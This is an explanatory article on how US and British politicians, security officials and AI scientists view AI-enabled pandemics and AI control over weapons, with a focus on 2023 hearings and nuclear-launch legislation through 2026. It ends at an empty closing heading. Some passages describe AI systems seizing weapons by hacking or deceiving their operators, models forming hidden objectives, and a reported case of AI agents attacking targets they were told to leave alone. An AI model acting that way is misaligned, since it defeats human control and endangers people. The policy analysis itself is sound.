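# How politicians, security officials and AI scientists see catastrophic risk from AI: engineered pathogens and control of weapons

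## The two fears and the people who hold them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause mass death or comparable damage, or help people cause it. Elected officials without technical training often raise two versions of this risk. In the biological version, someone uses AI to make a disease that spreads around the world. In the military version, machines rather than people end up controlling weapons, especially nuclear ones.

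Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned that "bad guys can use artificial intelligence to create new pandemics". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told a July 2023 hearing that he feared "a decision by AI to begin nuclear reaction to a nonexistent attack", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

A person can hold one of these fears without the other, and can hold either while wanting more AI. In 2024 Rounds and Senator Martin Heinrich introduced the MedShield Act, a bill for a federal programme that would use AI to watch for pathogens and speed up vaccines (Axios, 2024). A year later Rounds told a luncheon that winning the AI race with China takes machines that "make decisions at a rate that human people can't make" (Ripon Society, *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China*, 2025). People who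 worry about AI and weapons see that speed as a large part of the problem.

### Viruses of two kinds, and three ways to lose a weapon

Rounds worries about both kinds of virus, the pathogen (a disease-causing organism) and the malicious software that copies itself between computers. He chairs the Senate's armed-services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and he and Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the White House about the growing cyber threat from AI. The Senate Commerce Committee announced their letter in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The two dangers have little in common beyond the name. Malicious code can go from a model's output to a victim's machine in minutes, while a pathogen has to be made in a laboratory first. Defenders can often patch the flaw that the code uses, and developing a vaccine takes far longer than writing a patch.

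Specialists call a pathogen engineered when someone has deliberately altered or designed it rather than found it in nature. Toxins harm the people they reach but do not spread from person to person, so they cannot start a pandemic. News reports often group the two together. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing "pathogens or toxins", a phrase that covers both pandemic and poisoning risks.

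The phrase "AI taking control of the weapons" is even vaguer. It can describe three situations, and a machine takes control in only one of them.

People may hand the decision to attack over to a machine. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the usual terms. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected; "on the loop", the operator watches and can stop it; "out of the loop", the weapon is fully autonomous. US policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

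Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how people are ordered to use it as well as how it is built. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with its maker's chief executive. Definitions also vary. The Pentagon's wording is "select and engage", while S. 4697, a Senate bill before the U.S. Congress, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, which could include a system that only identifies targets.

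AI can also give false information to the people who decide whether to launch. Officers and leaders rely on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give nuclear orders. If AI in those systems reports missiles that do not exist, a person may order the response. Keeping a person in charge of the launch helps only if that person can check the warning independently.

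The second fear is weapons seizure, in which an AI system gains control of weapons against the will of the people in charge of them. The system might seize even a weapon that was not designed to be autonomous, by hacking into it or deceiving its operators. Weapons seizure is one form of loss of control, which means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way people cannot reverse. Discussions of loss of control usually also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it.

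AI has already acted against instructions, though the known cases involve computers and not weapons. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets they had been instructed to leave alone. The incident is evidence about whether AI agents obey instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get into a military network or do anything with a weapon once there.

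These situations call for different remedies. A rule about who may authorise an attack addresses delegation but does not prevent a false alarm. Better sensors and independent checks help with false alarms, but not with a system that ignores its orders. Blumenthal's sentence combines at least two of these situations, because an AI that "decides" to answer an attack that never came has wrongly concluded that there was an attack and has the authority, or the means, to act on that mistake.

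### From an AI answer to an outbreak

An AI model produces text, designs and instructions to software. To cause an outbreak with these, an attacker must get through four broad stages: knowledge, materials, laboratory work and release.

The case for concern is easiest to make about knowledge. The biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already have broader biological knowledge than any individual human. More specialised systems, called biological design tools, can propose new proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Much of this knowledge also has good uses. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher's point that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon.

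Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers. For more than two decades, the main safeguard has been screening, in which suppliers compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls this increasingly insufficient, citing research from late 2025 in which AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins got past most commercial screening programs. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier.

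Laboratory work depends on skills that people mostly learn by practice, such as noticing that an experiment has failed and working out why. Release, the final stage, does not guarantee a pandemic, because the pathogen has to spread faster than health authorities can find and contain it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers detection, attribution and response in their own chapters, apart from prevention.

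Experts disagree about which stage of an attack is hardest, and the answer affects how much AI could raise the risk. The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before. Suppose an attacker already has a 90 percent chance of finding the necessary knowledge without AI (the figures here are invented, since nobody knows the real ones). Perfect advice would then raise the overall chance by only about a ninth. If the starting figure is 10 percent, the same advice raises the overall chance tenfold. AI could also help at several stages at once, or lead more people to try.

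Part of the disagreement comes from picturing different attackers. A trained virologist already has most of the knowledge, so the barrier is more likely to be materials or willingness, while a beginner lacks nearly everything. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who directs a research group called Sculpting Evolution, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that new biotechnology is making it easier for untrained people to engineer pandemic-capable viruses. The interviewer contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where few people have the know-how and fewer can get the material. Someone who thinks hands-on skill is hard to teach in writing will find Esvelt's argument much less alarming, even if they agree about what information the models can provide.

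In 2023 congressional testimony, published by the Center for Health Security as *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, the center's director, Tom Inglesby, ranked two risks highest. AI could make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and it could help create entirely new biological constructs able to start a pandemic. Bringing back a known virus largely depends on access and technique. Creating a new one also requires designing it, and a design that looks promising on a computer may not work in a living body.

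The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), reports that heads of AI companies warn of AI-designed bioweapons, but quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

### The four groups

Here, a non-technical political figure is an elected or appointed politician, such as Rounds, with no training in AI, biology or weapons engineering. Rounds told Hult (2023), in *Q&A*, that he came to the subject through the Senate's cyber subcommittee, where he received the classified part of a report to the Defense Department on AI. Non-technical politicians can therefore be informed, but they depend on other people's technical judgement, and sometimes on material that voters cannot see.

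Security practitioners are current or former officials, officers or advisers who work or have worked on defence, intelligence or weapons policy. Biosecurity specialists are scientists or officials who work to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens. AI scientists build or study AI systems. Some now run companies that sell these systems, so they have a commercial interest as well as expert knowledge.

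None of the groups has a single opinion. At the hearing where Blumenthal spoke, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio testified that severe risks could come from malicious people using AI or from AI systems whose strategies depart from human values (transcript in Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). Five months later another prominent AI scientist, Andrew Ng, told senators in a statement to a forum Rounds co-hosted that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

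Some people belong to two groups. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is "the only PhD physicist in Congress", according to the *Full Biography* published by the Office of Congressman Bill Foster. In a statement on the office's *Science and Technology* page, he says he first programmed neural networks in the 1990s at Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory. He is a politician, but his worries are weak evidence of how colleagues without that background see the subject. Raj Panjabi, a physician who served as the White House's top biosecurity official, is both a biosecurity specialist and a security practitioner. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he wants clear triggers for government action before a crisis. Senator Todd Young is a less clear case. According to *There's a real urgency to be ready when that bioconvergence happens* (2025), an interview in Issues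 in Science and Technology, he chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a role that gives him unusual access to security and biology experts but does not make him one.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most of what is known about politicians' beliefs comes from public statements such as speeches, interviews, letters and bills. These show what a politician chose to say to a particular audience, not how likely they think an event is, and silence does not show a lack of concern. Politicians are also talking to voters. In his 2023 speech, Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced AI-made viruses as part of a "science fiction image" that gripped the constituents he met, and said that the witnesses' testimony reinforced such fears. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a summary saying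 that he cited experts who warned of diseases and of interference with nuclear weapons. The voters appear only in the full transcript below the summary.

Companies also have audiences, including regulators and investors. Anthropic's five cases are useful evidence that some people seek this kind of help, but they do not show that any of those people could have made a weapon.

Opinion surveys put the same question to many people, so they can show how views vary across a group, which a handful of quotations cannot. The results depend on who was willing to answer and on the wording, especially the catastrophe threshold, which is the number of deaths or amount of damage a survey uses to define a catastrophe. If one survey sets it at ten thousand deaths and another at a tenth of humanity, their percentages are not comparable. Surveys also measure only what people believe, so a large majority of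 officials may expect an attack and be wrong.

A probability forecast gives a number, ideally for a precisely defined event by a fixed date. This turns vague worry into something people can compare and, for ordinary events, check afterwards. A forecaster who says "70 percent" many times should be right about seven times in ten. Nobody can build up such a record on the end of civilisation. According to Honigsbaum, expert estimates of the chance that AI exterminates humanity range from 1 to 50 percent, which mainly reflects how much the experts disagree.

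Experiments come closest to testing the danger itself. The biological ones usually try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful task with AI than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls it "the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm" with AI's help. In a typical trial, researchers give one set of participants an AI model, give a comparison set only the ordinary tools, and score what each produces. AI will look more dangerous if the comparison set has poor resources than if it has good ones.

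The Commission reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. But a plan that is stronger on paper may not work, and no responsible researcher would test it by having volunteers make a pandemic virus. Trials have to stop early or use harmless substitutes, so researchers have to infer what would happen in the later stages. Experiments on weapons have a similar limit, because a model may behave differently in a simulated crisis than it would inside a real command system. Results also become outdated quickly. A trial that finds little uplift has tested only the models its participants used, and developers may have released stronger ones by the time people read the results.

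## 2023: senators and a British prime minister take up the fear of AI-made pathogens

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders. They wanted the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

The signatories mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only to show how seriously they took AI. They did not say that AI would cause either, and they gave no probability, date or mechanism. Within months, politicians were describing AI as a possible cause of both.

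On 25 July, three of the signatories gave some of the missing detail in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. They were Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award in computing for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

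### What Amodei claimed

Amodei (2023) made the most specific claim about pathogens, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He sorted the dangers of AI by when they might arrive. Bias and misinformation, he said, were already here. In two to three years, people might misuse systems that had become good at science and engineering. Later, AI might become autonomous enough that people struggled to control it. He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle period, and above all on biology.

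Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm, he wrote, require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that the AI models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these results, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would supply every step that was still missing, unless suitable guardrails were in place by then.

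The finding about 2023 models came from testing, but outsiders could not check it because Amodei, understandably, described the results only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. The forecast rested mostly on the growth of computing. Amodei measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. His growth rates for the three imply a combined increase of roughly six to twenty times a year. Such growth is a reason to expect much better models, but it cannot be used to predict when a model will be able to explain a particular laboratory technique, or whether a beginner could then carry it out. Later evidence partly supports the forecast. The stronger attack plans that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has described show AI helping with planning but not filling in every missing piece.

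Amodei's wording grew stronger during the hearing. His spoken opening statement left out the condition about guardrails. Answering a later question, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), which goes further than calling them "a substantial risk". Near the end he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "some chance of 2024". He also brought the condition back, saying that things would go very badly if nothing restrained what people could do with AI.

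### What the senators made of it

Blumenthal had read the testimony before he opened the hearing. He told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that he thought they might come sooner. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, only Amodei's opening statement gives a date for biological attacks. Bengio's range of "a few years or decades" was for AI reaching human-level intelligence. Blumenthal had attributed one company's forecast to several experts and rounded its "two to three years" down to two. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* did much the same, with "as little as two years".

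He kept other parts of Amodei's case. His explanation of why AI was moving so fast (more chips, faster chips, better algorithms) closely followed the written testimony, and he backed Amodei's main remedy, independent testing of new models.

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal said that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and imagined it developing a pandemic virus "on its own" or deciding by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they had described such dangers in their testimony. But Amodei's warning about biology concerned people using AI as a tool. He had counted machines acting on their own among the long-term risks.

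The witnesses gently corrected him. Amodei repeated his estimate of two to three years for biology and said truly autonomous AI was further off, though perhaps not by much. Bengio said it might take a few years or a couple of decades. The distinction between misuse and autonomous AI matters for policy because a company can cut off a customer who asks for help with a pathogen, but that wouldn't stop a system that tries to make one on its own.

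Blumenthal took the idea of AI acting against people's wishes from Bengio and Russell. Bengio had called for research on countermeasures against "rogue AIs". In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) also told the subcommittee that he and his fellow Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell warned that language models might be forming objectives of their own that nobody could discover. Blumenthal added the virus and the date from Amodei, and the combination was more frightening than anything in Amodei's testimony.

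The witnesses gave less support to Blumenthal's nuclear example, in which AI responds to an attack that never happened. He offered it as one of the "out-of-control scenarios" that a new agency should study, and he suggested legal limits on AI in nuclear warfare (a bill on launch decisions was already before Congress). In the opening statements, Russell came closest to this concern when he proposed banning algorithms that can decide to kill people, "particularly when attached to nuclear weapons". Amodei also mentioned nuclear technology in his written testimony, but as another field in which people might misuse AI.

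*US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), a Reuters story republished by TRT World, reported that both Democratic and Republican senators had expressed alarm about a biological attack. In the transcript, Blumenthal expresses that alarm, but the Republicans who spoke do not. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said that "the true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. His national security questions were about where companies make AI chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. He also asked about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent text for OpenAI for less than four dollars an hour. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

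*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, emphasizes Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spent most of her time on faked election material and telephone scams. Hawley still drew out Amodei's most precise dates by asking each witness what Congress should do right away.

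Reuters understated Amodei's claim by reporting him as saying that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. He had said that it could already help with some of the steps, though badly.

### Romney, smallpox and a dispute among experts

In his best-known remark about AI, on 19 September 2023, Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, said he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" rather than the camp that thought it would make everything better. According to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he was talking about AI in general, including its effect on jobs. He also expected "wonderful benefits" in medicine and business.

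Romney had spoken about pathogens at an event in Utah the month before the hearing, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. He said that about 100 scientists in the world could duplicate the smallpox virus, and that with AI a million people would be able to, "and a lot of them are really bad people". He attributed this to a recent briefing.

Amodei had warned that AI could enable more people to carry out an attack. Romney put the increase at ten-thousandfold and expressed none of Amodei's uncertainty. In the remarks KSL quoted, he did not say who had given the briefing or how they had arrived at the figure. The figure also makes sense only if a lack of knowledge, rather than of materials or laboratory skill, is the main thing stopping the other million people.

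Romney was frank about depending on experts. He told the September hearing that 76-year-olds like him were not going to work out how to regulate AI "because we can barely use our smartphone". He said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and that even this might be an overstatement.

The experts he was relying on disagreed. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, testified that existing AI could help people conceive, design and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. His claim, made only eight weeks after Amodei's, was bolder. The subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Alstott about reports that people could get weapons instructions out of a chatbot. He replied that researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND was still running an experiment that compared teams with and without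 AI.

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that screening DNA orders was probably a higher priority than chatbots. Amodei's argument depends on the opposite premise, that some of the crucial knowledge is hard to find. If Murdick was right, AI could answer questions about biology fluently and still add little to the danger.

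Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, noted that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, while in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists. Allen took this to show how far the cost and difficulty had fallen. But the cult's biological attacks failed despite its scientists, and a sceptic could reasonably take that as evidence of how much practical difficulty remained.

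### Sunak's speech and the papers behind it

On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety, British prime minister Rishi Sunak warned at the Royal Society in London that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Sunak, who had studied politics and economics and worked in finance, also warned of terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud, and quoted the May statement on extinction. He said that losing control of a superintelligent AI was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

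His government published a discussion paper on advanced AI around the same time, with two supporting papers. One of the supporting papers, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. It predicted that over the next 18 months AI would amplify existing threats more than it created new ones, and that digital threats such as hacking would be the most likely and most damaging. It also said that AI could help attackers assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Attackers would still need components, equipment and practical skill, according to the paper, but these barriers had been falling.

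The other supporting paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, came from the Government Office for Science and looked ahead to 2030. It reported that many experts considered an existential catastrophe very unlikely, but it found too little evidence to rule one out. According to the paper, an AI system would first need to be given, or to gain, some control over something like weapons or financial systems, and then defeat the safeguards. In the main discussion paper, officials acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological danger.

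Sunak stayed close to what his officials had written about loss of control. He called it unlikely, admitted that experts disagreed and told people not to panic. He was starker than his officials about biology, putting chemical and biological weapons first on his list although they ranked digital threats higher in the near term. He also did not go through the practical obstacles they had described.

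But Sunak said only that AI "could" make such weapons easier to build, and he gave no date. He sounded calmer than Blumenthal and wanted less done at once. Britain would set up an institute to test AI models but would not rush to regulate, while Blumenthal wanted a licensing system and a new agency. Anyone could also compare Sunak's speech with the papers, whereas Romney's audience in Utah had no way to do the same with his briefing.

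### The case against alarm, and Russell's answer

That December, Andrew Ng, who has founded several companies, argued against these fears at a closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Ng said that AI helps people make better decisions, and that nobody had given credible reasons for comparing it to nuclear weapons, which "blow up cities".

Ng's criticism is only partly fair to the May statement, whose signatories had compared the importance of the risks, not how they work. But Russell and Bengio had taken the analogy much further at the July hearing. Russell compared releasing a powerful model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and Bengio repeated Hinton's question of whether anyone would publish the code for nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Ng's criticism has more force against these comparisons, because a bomb-maker needs fissile material and nobody had shown that a chatbot's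 advice was nearly as essential to making a pathogen.

Ng also said that some groups benefit from fear of AI. Large companies may welcome licensing and reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" on new competitors. Non-profits can raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured", and individuals win attention and speaking fees. He accepted that some people who worry are sincere.

Like Ng, Hawley distrusted the big companies, but he wanted new laws to restrain them, while Ng feared that such laws would protect them. Motives are a good reason to check a claim, and Amodei's unpublished study needed checking, but they do not show that the claim is false. Ng himself had business interests in lighter regulation, while Bengio and Russell were university professors.

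Ng compared using AI to make a biological weapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. ChatGPT would sensibly suggest finding a good coach and training hard, but winning would still be very difficult. Most of the biologists he had asked thought that making a biological weapon would remain hard even with AI. He also expected well-funded drug companies to produce cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist group could create a dangerous organism, which would give an early warning.

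For an AI takeover that ends in human extinction, he offered a rough calculation covering the next hundred years:

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000
- other AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100
- it gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng said he meant the calculation to illustrate a method and that some of his assumptions were debatable. The result is extremely sensitive to them. Putting each step at 1 in 10 would give 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. The steps may also be linked, since a system clever enough to hide from other AI systems would probably be better at getting weapons too.

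Russell (2023) argued the opposite to the same forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. He said that an AI system can do enormous harm without a body or built-in weapons because it can already send email, buy services and hire people. He added that it might also gain access to remotely piloted weapons, autonomous weapons or missile systems. This possibility bears on the third of Ng's steps, but Russell did not estimate how likely it was.

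His evidence on biological risk was mixed. He cited a drug-discovery AI system that could easily be repurposed to propose thousands of toxic compounds, which raises a risk of poisoning rather than a pandemic. He also cited an exercise in which chatbots gave MIT students detailed advice on new pathogens. This is closer to the fear senators had voiced, but it doesn't show whether the students could have acted on the advice.

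Ng and Russell's underlying disagreement was about who should bear the burden of proof. Ng wanted officials to work out realistic scenarios and their odds, and to regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than the technology itself. Russell wanted developers to show regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them, as governments already require for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He wrote that it was far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

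Alexander Titus, a biotechnology specialist at the forum, said that every assessment he had seen found that language models could pull together information useful to an attacker (*Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, 2023). Each time, he had asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet. He thought this comparison would be the most useful evidence, but as far as he knew, nobody had made it.

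## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, 2023 to 2026

Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced a House bill on AI in nuclear launch decisions on 26 April 2023. This was three months before Blumenthal warned his hearing about AI responding to a nuclear attack that had not happened. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 1 May. Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Beyer had gone back to university to study machine learning. Markey and Buck trained as lawyers.

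### What the bill would forbid

The U.S. Senate bill *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would bar the government from paying for an autonomous weapon to carry out a nuclear launch, or to choose or engage the targets, unless people keep "meaningful human control" of the weapon. That control covers the choice and engagement of targets and the time, place and manner of the weapon's use.

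The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 but fixed it as of the bill's enactment, so the Pentagon could not weaken the ban later by rewriting the directive. A separate, non-binding passage states that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The definition leaves some hard cases because it sets no minimum for how much a person must understand or how long they must have to think. For example, a president with four minutes to approve a strike plan drawn up by software would still formally control the targets and the timing.

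Lieu said that under the law a person, "not a robot", would always control the use of nuclear weapons, as Klare and Rostampour (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*. Markey called the militarisation of AI "a new kind of nuclear threat" and wanted to keep AI "away from the nuclear button before it's too late". Buck was happy for the military to use AI in other ways, but called using it to deploy nuclear weapons "without a human chain of command and control" reckless and dangerous. The remarks by Markey and Buck appear in Musto (2023), *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation to keep artificial intelligence away*.

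In these remarks the sponsors worried about people delegating a nuclear launch to a machine. They did not accuse the Pentagon of planning this or estimate how likely it was. The bill only restricts funding from Congress, so it would do little to stop an AI system from hacking into a launch network and seizing weapons.

### Where AI could enter the decision

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the country seemed to be under attack, the order would come at the end of a chain that runs roughly like this:

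1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. Duty officers compare the signals and report how confident they are that an attack is real.
3. Senior commanders brief the president on the attack and on response options, which planners have prepared in advance.
4. The president chooses an option and confirms his or her identity with a code. Crews check that the order is genuine and launch.

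A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. The president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

AI could be used at any of these steps, for example to judge whether a bright spot in a satellite image is a missile, predict where the missile will land, draft response options or check that an order is authentic. Klare and Rostampour wrote that the Pentagon was integrating advanced AI widely as it modernised its nuclear command systems, and that some analysts feared this would weaken human control over launches.

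False warnings of nuclear attack are much older than modern AI. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers at the North American air defence headquarters, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of one. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because the satellites showed only five missiles and the radars showed none.

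Both times, people could check one source against another. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment could make that check harder, unless its designers also let people see the original signals.

A very reliable warning system can make people trust it too much. As an invented example, suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. False alarms are then a hundred times as common as real attacks, so an alarm has about a 99 percent chance of being false. Yet an officer could easily serve a whole career without seeing the system make a mistake, and that experience would give them reason to trust it.

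If better AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm was false would fall to about 91 percent. Faster analysis could also give the president more time. But the officers would have even less experience of the system being wrong.

The 2023 bill does not address this problem. A president who believed a false warning and ordered a strike would have complied with the bill, because a person made the decision.

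### What the United States already required

Existing policy was broader than the bill in one respect. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill quotes, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers warnings and advice as well as the launch. The State Department urged other countries to adopt a similar rule in February 2023, and President Biden restated the American rule in an October 2024 memorandum, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024).

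The policy does not specify how much the human in the loop has to do. That human could be an officer who reads a machine's conclusion aloud to a general or one who spends two minutes trying to prove the machine wrong, and only the second offers much protection.

Musto described the bill as writing existing Pentagon policy into law. Military leaders told reporters that they already kept people in charge. In *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, Kasperowicz reported that advisers at US Central Command said they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options while humans had the final say. The advisers were talking about tactical decisions, though, so their comments are only indirect evidence about nuclear ones.

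Putting the rule in statute would still make it harder to change, because a new administration can issue a new posture review, but only Congress can repeal a statute. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order shows how easily a president can reopen a policy that exists only inside the executive branch, though it does not mean that Trump wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

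### A dead bill and its successors

The bill never got a vote of its own. House leaders referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB2894* (2023) lists no later action. Marcus Molinaro of New York, another Republican, later joined its supporters in the House. The Senate version died in committee when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023).

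Markey and Lieu had also tried to attach the idea to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Related wording got into that law in December 2024, as section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three such safeguards:

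- the working of the weapons themselves
- the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Section 1638 covers the checking of orders, which the 2023 bill did not mention, but it is weaker in other ways. It states a policy about what "should" happen and does not cut off any funding. It also covers carrying out the president's decision but not the warnings and advice that inform it, which the 2022 policy included.

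In the same section, Congress also said that "considered use" of AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided that it does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, called it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The provision sets out what the Pentagon should aim for, but includes no test that a system must pass before the military connects it to a warning network. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* therefore overstates the provision's effect when it says the provision "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

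A real ban came closer in 2026. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced a bill that would stop the Pentagon using AI to launch nuclear weapons and would also limit autonomous weapons and domestic spying. Her office announced it in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). In June she told reporters that she expected her wording to be in the first draft of the next defence act, and that "base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement" (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

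The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces most of the draft's AI language to a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The Senate version of the 2023 bill had died in the same committee about a year and a half earlier.

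The draft is narrower on targeting than the 2023 bill, in which Markey and Lieu sought to stop autonomous systems from selecting nuclear targets without human control. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting a week before the committee finished, but the committee left it out. Under the draft, software could still choose what a missile would hit as long as a person decided to fire it.

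The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom: it directed the department to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on its own draft and on the bill the House had passed in July. The nuclear ban will become law only if the final act that Congress passes and the president signs includes it.

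### Would rivals do the same?

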